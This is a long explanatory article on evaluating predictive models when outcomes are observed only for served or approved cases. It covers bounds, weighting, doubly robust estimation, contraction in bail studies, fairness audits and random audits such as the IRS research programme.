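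Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors test 80 of the sick people in group A and 60 of those in group B, and the records list the untested sick people as healthy. A model flags 100 people in each group, 70 of whom have the disease. If the sick people it flags are as likely to have been tested as the other sick people in their group, the records will show 56 of the 70 as sick in group A but only 42 in group B.

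The model's precision is 70% for both groups, but it appears to be 56% for group A and 42% for group B. An auditor would see a disparity that comes entirely from the testing. Measured recall is correct in this example, at 70% for both groups (56 of 80 in group A and 42 of 60 in group B).

The same records could also hide a real disparity. A model that flagged exactly the 60 sick people in group B whom doctors had tested would have perfect precision and recall in those records, although it missed the other 40.

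According to the University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data*, testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for white emergency patients than for Black patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaints and the same urgency rating on arrival. This was partly because doctors admitted white patients to hospital more often. The gap is much smaller than the one in the example, but it covers all patients, sick or healthy. The error in the metrics depends on the gap among the sick, which can't be measured from testing records alone.

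## What can be worked out about outcomes nobody observed?

Few operators have a random sample like Monedo's. Most have features for everyone who applied but outcomes only for the cases they served. On their own, these records support only a range of answers about the population. To narrow the range or get a single number, an analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes or about how people made the decisions.

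### Bounds that need no assumptions

Version 2 of the help service got 540 of 1,000 requests right and declined 400, so its accuracy on the population could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

Analysts call these worst-case bounds. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, credit the classic version to the economist Charles Manski. For any score between 0 and 1, with coverage *c* and a served-case average of *a*:

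*c* × *a* ≤ *E*[*m*] ≤ *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*)

The width of the range is 1 − *c*, the share of cases without an outcome. Ten times as many requests would make both ends more precise but still leave 40 points between them. The method also needs a score with a known minimum and maximum. If a single bad case could cost any amount of money, the average cost has no upper bound.

The range is often narrower when the question is whether one system beats another. D'Amour explains a bound that Ben-Michael and colleagues derived for comparing human decisions with those of an untried AI system. Suppose loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and a model would have approved 100 of those 300. Both would refuse the other 200, so those applicants don't affect the comparison. The applicants whom the officers approved have repayment records, so the only unknown is how many of the 100 would repay. The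 model makes 100 errors that the officers avoided if they would all default, and avoids 100 errors that the officers made if they would all repay.

The difference in error rates therefore has a range 20 points wide. In general, the width is (1 + *ℓ*) times the share of applicants in doubt, where *ℓ* is the loss from a wrong refusal divided by the loss from a wrong approval. So a model that overturns few of the officers' refusals can be compared with them quite precisely, even if they refuse most applicants.

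### How assumptions narrow the range

The operator of the help service probably believes something about the declined requests. The table shows what several beliefs would imply for version 2.

| Assumption about the 400 declined requests | Model's accuracy on them | Model accuracy on the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 54–94% |
| No easier than the served requests | 0–90% | 54–90% |
| No easier, but at most 30 points harder | 60–90% | 78–90% |
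| Just like the served requests | 90% | 90% |

The assumption in the second row is plausible for a service that declines the requests it is unsure about, but it removes only 4 points. Most of the reduction comes from the 30-point limit in the third row, which the operator has no data to support.

Starting from the accuracy the operator needs can be more useful. If the operator needs 80% accuracy on the population, the model would have to get at least 65% of the declined requests right, because 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80. Staff who know the requests can then discuss whether 65% is realistic.

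Some assumptions are easier to check. If version 2 is just version 1 with a stricter threshold, version 1's results for the same 1,000 requests also apply to version 2, and the range shrinks to version 1's 72–82%. The operator can confirm from its own code that the two versions use the same model.

### Weighting the served cases

If outcomes are missing at random, inverse probability weighting can let each observed case stand in for unobserved ones with the same recorded features. If π(*X*) is the chance that a case with features *X* has its outcome observed, each observed case counts 1/π(*X*) times:

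estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *S* × *m* / π(*X*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the population, and the sum runs over all of them. Unobserved cases have *S* = 0, so they add nothing to the sum.

Suppose the help service records whether each request is simple or complex, and version 2 has these results:

| | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Served | 450 | 150 | 600 |
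| Right answers | 432 | 108 | 540 |
| Chance of being served | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy on served requests | 96% | 72% | 90% |

Each served simple request is weighted by 1/0.9 and each served complex request by 1/0.3. The weighted number of right answers is 432/0.9 + 108/0.3 = 480 + 360 = 840, so the estimate is 84%. This is below the 90% measured on served cases because complex requests make up half of the population but only a quarter of the served cases.

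An analyst could also predict the outcome of each case from its features and average the predictions over everyone. With 96% for simple requests and 72% for complex ones, that gives 84% too. A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts with a prediction for every case, μ(*X*), and uses the weighted errors on observed cases to correct it:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [ μ(*X*) + (*S* / π(*X*)) × (*m* − μ(*X*)) ]

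Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts 90% accuracy for both types. Served simple requests then have 27 more right answers than predicted (432 against 405), and served complex requests have 27 fewer (108 against 135). The correction is 27/0.9 − 27/0.3 = −60 right answers, which brings the estimate from 90% back to 84%.

| Chance of being served | Predicted accuracy | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
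| Right (90% and 30%) | Right (96% and 72%) | 84% |
| Right | Wrong (90% for both) | 84% |
| Wrong (60% for both) | Right | 84% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90% |

The estimate is correct if either of its two components is correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. In practice both are usually slightly wrong, and the bias then depends on the product of their errors. If each is off by about a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

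### Why a fixed threshold defeats both methods

The 84% depends on two conditions. Within each type, the declined requests must be like the served ones (missing at random), and every type must have some chance of being served (overlap). Overlap holds here, but missing at random almost certainly doesn't, because version 2 declines the requests it is least confident about within each type.

If version 2 is version 1 with a stricter threshold, 84% is impossible, because version 1's results put the model's accuracy at no more than 82%. The doubly robust method also gives 84%. Having two chances to be right doesn't help, because the records from both types leave out the reason for the refusals.

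Adding the confidence score to the recorded features makes missing at random hold, but overlap then fails, as it does for a scorecard with a hard cut-off. Below the threshold, π(*X*) is zero, so the weight 1/π(*X*) is undefined. A doubly robust estimator can still produce a number, but for requests below the threshold it relies entirely on predictions extrapolated from requests above the threshold.

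Leaving the score out violates the missing-at-random assumption, and including it removes overlap. Manual overrides don't reliably solve this. A loan officer who approves a few applicants below the cut-off creates some overlap, but probably picks them for reasons that aren't on file.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) explains why standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain everything that affected the decision. It suggests using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. If many experts would consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst treats its missing outcome as bad.

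Filling in missing outcomes with the verdicts experts agree on works if they agree because they are right. It would do harm for women whom doctors under-test for heart disease, because doctors who share that habit also agree with one another. The Bayesian evaluation that Kozodoi and colleagues tested fills in missing outcomes with a scorecard's estimates instead. An operator that can still change its decisions can create overlap by serving a random few of the cases it would normally decline.

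### A model that moves to another hospital

A hospital that wants to adopt a model developed elsewhere has a further problem. The developers know outcomes only for the patients their own doctors tested, and the new hospital may have different patients and no outcomes at all. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the doubly robust method to this situation. They show that the model's average error at the new hospital equals

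*E*_old[ (*p*_new(*X*) / *p*_old(*X*)) × (*S* / π(*X*)) × *L* ]

where *L* is the model's error on a patient, and *p*_new and *p*_old measure how common patients with features *X* are at each hospital. Suppose a certain kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and doctors at the old one test half of them. Each tested patient of that kind then counts four times.

This formula is the weighting half of the method. The full estimator also predicts the model's error for every patient at the new hospital, then corrects those predictions using the weighted errors from tested patients at the old one. It fits the predictions and weights on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that a flexible machine-learning method isn't evaluated on the same data it was fitted to.

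Ulichney and Coston assume that outcomes at the old hospital are missing at random and that overlap holds there. They also assume that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals, and that the old hospital has enough patients of every kind seen at the new one.

They tested the method on eICU, a database of over 200,000 US intensive care admissions. They trained a model at a hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In the main test, they used the patients' real features but simulated the outcomes so that they could calculate the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a recorded outcome.

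The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for the different mix of patients became more biased as testing depended more on age. One that corrected only for missing outcomes had little bias where the patient mix didn't change but was biased elsewhere. Simply multiplying the two sets of weights also gave substantial bias. The new estimator's advantage was smaller in total error, which includes random variation. A simpler estimator did about as well at two of the hospitals, and results at the third were too imprecise to rank the methods.

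A second test used real laboratory results for four conditions, including signs of heart damage and low blood oxygen. The estimators sometimes disagreed widely. For BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, correcting only for missing outcomes gave a much lower estimate of the error than the full method did at two hospitals. The choice of method therefore matters, but nobody can tell which estimate was closer to the truth, because it is unknown what the tests that doctors never ordered would have shown.

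Ulichney and Coston also violated each assumption in turn in synthetic data. When an unrecorded factor affected both testing and the outcome, every estimator became more biased as the factor grew stronger. When patients in one tail of the population had no chance of having their outcomes recorded, the new estimator stayed unbiased. That is encouraging, but the other patients in this data evidently provided enough information about the tail. A lender with a hard cut-off can't check whether its rejected applicants are as predictable.

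### Contraction: using a lenient judge's records

Contraction, a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed for decisions such as bail, relies on cases being assigned to judges as if at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's records show what happened to some people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. The method does not require a record of everything a judge sees in court.

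To compare an algorithm with a strict judge, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Find the most lenient judge and take all of that judge's cases.
2. Use the algorithm to score the defendants whom this judge released. All of them have a known outcome.
3. Choose the strict judge's release rate as the target.
4. Starting with the highest risk scores, move defendants on paper from "released" to "jailed" until the release rate matches the target.
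5. Count the failures among those still released, and divide by all the lenient judge's cases.
6. Compare this failure rate with the strict judge's.

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict one releases 80, of whom 14 miss it. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and 6 of them turn out to have missed their date. That leaves 80 released defendants and 12 failures, so the algorithm's failure rate is 12% against the strict judge's 14%. (With so few cases the difference could easily be chance.)

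Contraction works because the algorithm only jails more people, so the analyst never needs the outcome of someone who stayed in jail. If the algorithm instead chose whom to release from among all defendants, at the judges' overall release rate, each newly released defendant would take the place of someone the judges had released. In the worst case, all of the newly released defendants would miss their court dates, so worst-case bounds could never show that the algorithm was better.

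Contraction tests the algorithm only in combination with a lenient judge, who screens defendants first, and the algorithm then jails some of those the judge would release. The method can't show how the algorithm would do alone or at a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It also uses outcomes from only one judge's cases, unless the analyst groups several lenient judges together.

### What the New York bail study found

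In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that state law required judges to consider.

The first comparison is between strict and lenient judges. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk. If strict judges differed only in having a lower tolerance for risk, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the ones lenient judges release. If the strictest judges had chosen the same number of extra people by predicted risk, they could have cut missed court dates by about three quarters more than they did. Or they could have matched their actual reduction while jailing about half as many extra people.

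The study's best-known figures come from a policy simulation. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm would reduce failures (which the paper calls crime) by up to 24.7%. With no increase in failures, it would reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Both results involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate outcomes that nobody had observed. This makes the results weaker evidence than the comparison of strict and lenient judges, which uses observed outcomes for defendants whom a lenient judge released.

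Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime, including violent crime, could be reduced while also reducing racial disparities. These results come from simulations on past cases, so they don't show what judges would do if a court gave them the algorithm's scores.

### Did judges get similar defendants?

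Cases are rarely assigned to judges completely at random. A judge on the night shift may see different kinds of arrests from one who sits on weekday mornings, and courts in different boroughs serve different people. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who worked in the same court at about the same time.

An analyst can partly check the assumption that defendants are assigned to judges effectively at random. If it holds, strict and lenient judges in the same court should see defendants with similar charges, ages and prior records. The analyst can combine these features into a predicted risk for every defendant, including those in jail, and compare the average across judges. Differences larger than chance would produce are evidence against the assumption. Similar averages support it, but they can't rule out differences in features that the court didn't record.

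Outcomes can also show that two judges saw different mixes of defendants. Suppose that in 30% of one judge's cases the defendant is released and misses the court date, while in 80% of another's the defendant is released and appears. If both judges saw the same mix, at least 30% of defendants would miss their date if released and at least 80% would appear. That adds up to 110%, so the mixes must have differed. Real data will rarely fail this test so clearly, and passing it is only weak evidence that the mixes were the same.

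Random assignment isn't enough either, because the outcome must depend only on whether a judge releases the defendant, not on which judge decides. D'Amour describes this condition in Ben-Michael and colleagues' framework. The condition could fail if one judge sets stricter conditions of release than another, or explains the court date more clearly.

### Combining several decision-makers

An operator that can run a randomised trial of two live systems can learn more than either system's records show. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to loan officers working alone or to officers with AI advice.

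| Per 100 applicants | Officers alone | Officers with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 60 | 58 |
| Approved and defaulted | 10 | 7 |
| Refused | 30 | 35 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But random assignment means that the two groups contain the same share of good payers, apart from chance. If officers with advice approved 2 fewer good payers per 100 applicants, they must have refused 2 more. They also approved 3 fewer bad payers. If both kinds of error count equally, the advice reduced errors by one per 100 applicants overall. If a wrong refusal counts double, the advice made decisions slightly worse.

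This difference is a central result of Ben-Michael and colleagues. D'Amour shows that it can be calculated from the acceptance and failure rates that Lakkaraju and colleagues had already recommended. The calculation adds an explicit weight for each kind of error, including wrong refusals, which repayment records leave out.

The trial also narrows the bounds for a third system that nobody has deployed. Suppose a model would approve 60 of every 100 applicants. Among those 60, strict officers approved 40 who repaid and 2 who defaulted, and permissive officers approved 38 who repaid and 8 who defaulted. The permissive officers' records alone leave 14 of the 60 unknown. But because applicants were assigned to officers at random, both groups' figures apply to the model's 60, which must include at least 40 good payers and at least 8 bad ones. That leaves 12 unknown, so the bound is tighter than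 one from contraction, which uses only the officers with the highest approval rate.

Chen, Li and Mao treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, an economist's term for something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. They ask when several decision-makers would be enough to calculate a model's exact error rate instead of a range. The key step is to find the risk of the whole population, for people with the same recorded features. Under one further assumption, it is

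*P*(*y* = 1) = Cov(*Sy*, *Z*) / Cov(*S*, *Z*)

where *Z* identifies the decision-maker and Cov is the covariance. With two judges, this is the difference in their failure rates divided by the difference in their release rates.

In the bail example, the lenient judge released 10 more defendants per 100 and had 4 more failures, so the formula gives a risk of 40% for all defendants. This is impossible, because the lenient judge released 90 of every 100 defendants and 72 of them appeared in court. Even if all 10 detained defendants would have missed their date, adding them to the 18 who did gives at most 28%.

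The formula fails here because it uses the risk of the extra defendants, whom only the lenient judge released, as the risk for everyone. This is justified only if the effect of a judge's leniency on a defendant's chance of release is unrelated to the defendant's unrecorded risk. In bail, leniency probably matters most for borderline defendants and very little for those whom every judge considers safe. Chen and colleagues regard the conditions for an exact answer as too strong for many applications, and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail. The simplest bounds use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit from any judge's records, which gives 18–28% in this example.

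### Error rates for different groups

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when an auditor compares groups, because decision-makers may have left many more outcomes unobserved in one group than in the other. Suppose judges see 100 defendants from each of two groups, and release 90 from group A and 60 from group B. A model flags some defendants as high-risk, including everyone the judges jailed.

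| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed their court date | 20, of whom the model flagged 12 | 12, of whom the model flagged 6 |
| Released and appeared | 70, of whom the model flagged 14 | 48, of whom the model flagged 12 |
| Jailed | 10, all flagged | 40, all flagged |
| Share of all defendants flagged | 36% | 58% |
| Recall among released defendants | 60% | 50% |
| Possible recall among all defendants | 60–73% | 50–88% |
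| False positive rate among released defendants | 20% | 25% |
| Possible false positive rate among all defendants | 20–30% | 25–59% |

Among released defendants, the model has higher recall for group A. In the full population, recall could be 23 points higher for group A or 28 points higher for group B, so the data don't determine which group has higher recall. The range of possible recall is much wider for group B because judges jailed four times as many of its members. Harsher treatment of a group in the past therefore makes the model's errors on that group harder to audit.

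The share of defendants the model flags can be calculated without knowing what any defendant would have done. It measures how the model treats groups, but it can't measure the model's accuracy because it doesn't take outcomes into account.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that fairness measures are especially misleading when computed only on cases with known outcomes. They define disparities over the full population and look for the smallest and largest disparities among all models with similar overall accuracy. An auditor can then check whether a lender could have used a similarly accurate model that treated groups more evenly. On a real credit-scoring dataset, they built a model with smaller disparities than the one they started from. However, they handle missing outcomes by assuming that the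 recorded features account for the selection, so their results could be wrong if that assumption is false.

### When an alternative is better whatever the missing outcomes are

Under US employment law, a selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group may be unlawful even when the employer can justify it, if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study when an auditor can determine whether such an alternative exists despite missing outcomes.

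A new rule counts as an improvement here if it is at least as accurate for both groups and the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions is no larger, with at least one of these strictly better. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of results that no available rule can improve on in this way. When outcomes are missing, both the current rule's accuracy and the frontier are uncertain. An auditor can't assume the worst case for each separately, because both depend on the same missing outcomes.

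To compare a new rule with the current one, an evaluator can assume that the current rule's decision was correct in every case where the outcome is missing. This assumption is the least favorable to the new rule, so if the new rule still performs better, it would also perform better under any other way of filling in the outcomes.

For example, suppose a group has 1,000 applicants and 700 known outcomes. On those 700, the current rule makes 140 errors and a challenger makes 90. The rules disagree on 30 of the 300 applicants with unknown outcomes, and they make the same errors on the other 270. In the worst case for the challenger, the current rule is right about all 30. Leaving out the shared errors, the challenger then makes 90 + 30 = 120 errors and the current rule makes 140, so the challenger's error rate across the whole group is at least 2 percentage points lower. If the rules disagreed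 on 60 applicants with unknown outcomes, the worst case would be 150 errors against 140, and the auditor couldn't be sure that the challenger was better.

Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed accuracy gain for both groups, among rules that don't widen the gap in decisions. If no guaranteed gain exists, the current rule may be on the frontier for some possible set of missing outcomes, but not necessarily for the real ones.

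The paper proves these results for yes-or-no outcomes and doesn't yet apply them to real data. Its bounds hold even if decision-makers use information that isn't on file, but they still require overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of a recorded good outcome and some chance of a recorded bad one. The bounds therefore don't apply to a lender that never approves anyone below a fixed score.

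## How can outcomes be collected for cases the system would turn away?

An operator that is still running its system can collect some of the missing outcomes instead of relying on assumptions alone.

### A random audit

Version 2 of the help service declined 400 of its 1,000 requests. To audit them, the operator draws 100 of the 400 at random, switches off the threshold so that the model has to answer, and asks staff to check the answers without sending them to anyone. Suppose 40 of the 100 are right. The model would then have got about 160 of the 400 right, so its estimated accuracy on the population is

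(540 + 400 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 70%.

Staff counted the 540 directly, so the only uncertainty comes from the sample. A share of 40% in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of such samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, of the true share. Declined requests make up 40% of the population, so the margin on the population figure is 0.4 × 9.6, or about 4 points.

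| Declined requests audited | Margin for accuracy on declined requests | Margin for accuracy on the population |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 400 | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, so larger samples would have to include requests from several months. The formula overstates the margin when the sample is a large share of the group. For this month's requests alone, 100 audits out of 400 give a margin closer to 3 points, and auditing all 400 would leave no sampling error.

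Without the audit, the operator knew only that the model's accuracy was between 54% and 94%. The audit's estimate of 66–74% is inconsistent with both the 84% from weighting by type of request and the 90% from assuming declined requests are like served ones. If version 2 is just version 1 with a stricter threshold, its accuracy is at least 72%, so the true figure would be in the upper part of the audit's range.

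The operator can also use the same sample to measure the fallback. If staff contact the 100 users and find that 50 solved their problem another way, the population outcome rate is about 54% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. On these figures, the fallback does better than the model would on declined requests, so the operator shouldn't simply remove the threshold.

An audit can also have missing outcomes. Suppose staff judge 40 of the 100 answers right and 40 wrong, and can't decide on the other 20. Reporting 50% would assume that the undecided answers are right as often as the rest. Without that assumption, the number of right answers could be anywhere from 40 to 60, which puts the population estimate between 70% and 78% before allowing for sampling error.

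### When the outcome is rare

A simple random sample is inefficient when the operator is looking for something uncommon. Suppose 24 of the 400 declined requests came from people who needed urgent help. A random sample of 100 would contain about six of them, and the estimated total would typically be off by about eight.

Now suppose a keyword search picks out 40 requests that look urgent. Twenty of these are urgent, as are four of the other 360. The operator audits all 40 and a random 60 of the 360. Each of those 60 had a one-in-six chance of selection, so it counts as six requests. If staff find 20 urgent requests in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 20 + 6 = 26. With the same 100 audits, the typical error falls to between four and five.

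In general, the operator learns the most from a fixed number of audits by sampling more heavily where outcomes vary most. But every group needs some chance of being selected. If staff audited only the 40 requests that the keyword search found, they would never learn about the four urgent ones it missed.

### Accepting some cases for real

Unlike the help service, a lender has to make real loans to run an audit. Monedo's random sample of 1,967 loans included about 530 more bad loans than expected from the same number of ordinary approvals.

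A company that screens card payments for fraud can let through a small share of the payments it would block, then wait to see which ones the cardholders dispute. Unequal probabilities help to limit the cost. Suppose its model would block 10,000 payments in a month:

| Fraud score | Payments the model would block | Share let through | Let through | Legitimate | Estimated legitimate payments in the group |
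|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2% | 160 | 64 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 |
| Very high | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 1 | 1 × 200 = 200 |

About 34% of the payments the model would block are therefore legitimate. To get this estimate, the company lets through 105 fraudulent payments. The lower rate for very high scores limits the fraud but makes the estimate for that group unreliable. One more legitimate payment among the ten would raise the overall figure by two percentage points.

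*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, recommends accepting a small loss in a filter's performance to get clean data. Its example, which *Training-Serving Skew* reproduces, is a filter that blocks 75% of unwanted messages. Training the next model only on delivered messages that users report as spam would bias it. If the operator instead delivers a held-out 1% of all traffic unfiltered, the filter still blocks at least 74% of unwanted messages.

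Holding out traffic causes a larger relative increase in the unwanted messages that reach users when the filter is better. In Zinkevich's example, the filter blocks 75% of unwanted messages, and holding out 1% of traffic raises the share that reaches users from 25% to 25.75%. If a filter blocks 99%, the same holdout nearly doubles that share, from 1% to 1.99%. The operator of such a filter would probably want a much smaller held-out group.

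### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service has run random audits alongside targeted ones for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the two programmes. Operational audits target returns likely to understate the tax due. The National Research Program audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups defined by income and tax credits.

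The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it recently put at $441 billion. It also uses them to train a model that scores returns for operational audits. Because the model isn't trained on the results of operational audits, it avoids the retraining loop that affects lenders and police forces.

Random audits are unpopular because many fall on people who paid the right amount of tax, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to cut the programme further. They therefore tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. They treated this as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options and sees the reward only for the ones it picks.

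Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A formula turns the predictions into weights. One setting makes the weights nearly equal, and another concentrates them on the riskiest returns.
3. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average weight, then picks a return at random from that bin.
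5. To estimate underpayment in the population, it weights each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The test used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with the results available a year later. Every method chose at random for the first two years. The table shows the total extra tax found and the error in the estimate of average underpayment, as a percentage of the true value. Bias and spread are the mean and standard deviation of that error over 20 repetitions.

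| How the method chose returns and made its estimate | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, with a model's estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random, with a model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same choices, with an estimate from the random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
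| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing which returns to audit by predicted revenue more than tripled the tax found. The last five rows differ in revenue only within the margin of error, but their population estimates differ greatly. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions biased the estimate by 16.4%, and making about 10% of the audits random cut that bias to 6.1%.

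Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because it guarantees an unbiased estimate, but its estimates vary more than those of the biased method in the third row. If we combine bias and spread into one typical error (the square root of the sum of their squares), the biased method has an error of about 10%, against 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. In a single year, the biased method would usually be closer to the truth.

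The argument for the unbiased method is that its errors tend to cancel out over several years or with more audits, while a bias can persist. An agency that relied on the model's estimate would also need a random sample to tell how large the bias was. US federal guidance from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less, although later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

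The experiment may also overstate how well the greedy method in the second row works. The method's first two years of training data were randomly sampled, and the returns varied so much from year to year that its later data still covered a wide range of them. A lender whose first records come from a strict scorecard has neither advantage.

### Policies that accept some cases in order to learn

The IRS needs a population estimate for its own sake, but other operators mainly want to improve their future decisions. Researchers have designed policies that accept some doubtful cases for that purpose.

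*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* proposes "exploring" policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. That chance doesn't have to be the same for everyone. The selection doesn't have to be random either, so a lender could, for example, accept every *n*th applicant.

The policy maximises the average value of *d* × (*y* − *c*), where *d* is 1 for an acceptance, *y* is 1 for a repaid loan, and *c* is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. If *c* is 0.7, a repaid loan is worth 0.3, a default is worth −0.7 and a refusal is worth 0. After each round, the method updates the policy using the observed outcomes, weighting each one by the inverse of the applicant's chance of acceptance.

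One version, the semi-logistic policy, accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, so it never turns away a promising applicant at random. Below zero, the chance of acceptance falls with the score, to 27% at −1 and 5% at −3.

The paper compared these exploring policies with fixed thresholds on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, treating each decision as whether to grant parole. The thresholds did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher average value, even counting their early mistakes. This was a simulation on people whose outcomes were already known, and the paper acknowledges that those records probably had selective labels too.

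*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes the losses incurred while learning in the objective. It starts with loan applicants who all look alike, so the only unknown is their overall success rate. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each decision count slightly less than the last. The lender keeps accepting applicants as long as the expected value of the next loan plus the value of what it might learn is above zero.

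For example, suppose *c* is 0.8 and a lender thinks a new type of applicant is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%. The average is 75%, so the next loan has an expected loss of 0.05, and a lender that considers only that loan will refuse it. But the lender could make 20 loans and continue only if at least 16 are repaid, which leads to the right choice about 95% of the time. With γ at 0.99, the trial is expected to cost about 0.9 and bring in about 3.5 afterwards. With γ at 0.9, later gains are discounted so heavily that the same trial is expected to lose about 0.4 overall.

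Wei proves that the best policy under discounting is a threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A help service using it would be less likely to drop refund questions after seven right answers out of ten, because ten answers are weak evidence. But it might still drop them eventually, and if that were a mistake, no later outcomes would reveal it. The best policy allows this risk because learning more would require answering more questions that the service might get wrong. If later decisions count as much as earlier ones over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance.

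*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants with different features. When there are few types of applicant, the lender runs a separate policy for each. Otherwise, a model estimates the success rate, and the lender retrains it on resampled data to judge how confident to be in that estimate. These policies consistently outperformed the alternatives when there were few types, and were less sensitive to their settings in the general case.

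An exploration policy concentrates its trials where they are most likely to change a decision, and it changes the chance of acceptance as results come in, so it can't replace a random audit. An analyst can still estimate a population metric by weighting the accepted cases, provided the operator recorded each case's chance of acceptance and none of the chances were zero. Wei's discounted policy accepts or refuses with certainty, so once it stops accepting a type of case, it produces no further outcomes of that type to weight. An operator that wants both better decisions and a trustworthy population metric can reserve a small random sample that the exploration policy can't alter.

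### Where random acceptance would do harm

Complete randomisation would give the cleanest data, but in bail it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, as *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* points out. A defendant released for the sake of data might hurt someone. Detaining someone the judge would have released is even harder to defend, and it would produce no outcome data. Either choice would conflict with a court's duty to decide each case on its merits.

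Errors that cost the institution less can also harm people. A borrower who defaults on an experimental loan may end up with debt and a damaged credit record, and the lender's accounts don't include these harms. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and that such an audit can affect whether they comply in future.

Randomising is easiest to defend when both options are acceptable by current standards. The withheld hospital alerts in Corbin and colleagues' simulation meet this condition, since the patient gets a blood test that the doctor was going to order anyway. An operator can also restrict random acceptance to borderline cases, but the outcomes of the other rejected cases then remain unknown. If a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants and is willing to experiment with only 300 of them, the repayment rate across all applicants can't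 be narrowed to a range less than 10 percentage points wide, however many loans it makes, because the outcomes for the other 100 are missing.

Sometimes a professional has to approve each request for an outcome. Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *SEL-BALD*, consider a model that selects biopsies for doctors to order, or insurance claims for investigators to look into, because the results would improve its predictions. Doctors may never approve some biopsies because ordering them would go against medical practice. A method that ignores this may keep selecting the same kind of case, so doctors spend time reviewing requests that produce no data.

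Gao and colleagues multiply the expected information from each case by the estimated chance that the professional will approve it. They also give some weight to cases that would show what the professional is likely to approve. This wastes fewer requests, but it directs data collection towards cases that people were already willing to investigate, and it doesn't create overlap where the chance of approval is zero.

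### Later records

When an operator can't accept cases at random, other records may show what happened to the cases it turned away. Credit bureau records may show how a refused applicant handled a loan from another lender. Schubert and colleagues used heart attacks and deaths within 30 days as outcomes for patients who never had a definitive test. The help service could check whether people it declined came back with the same problem.

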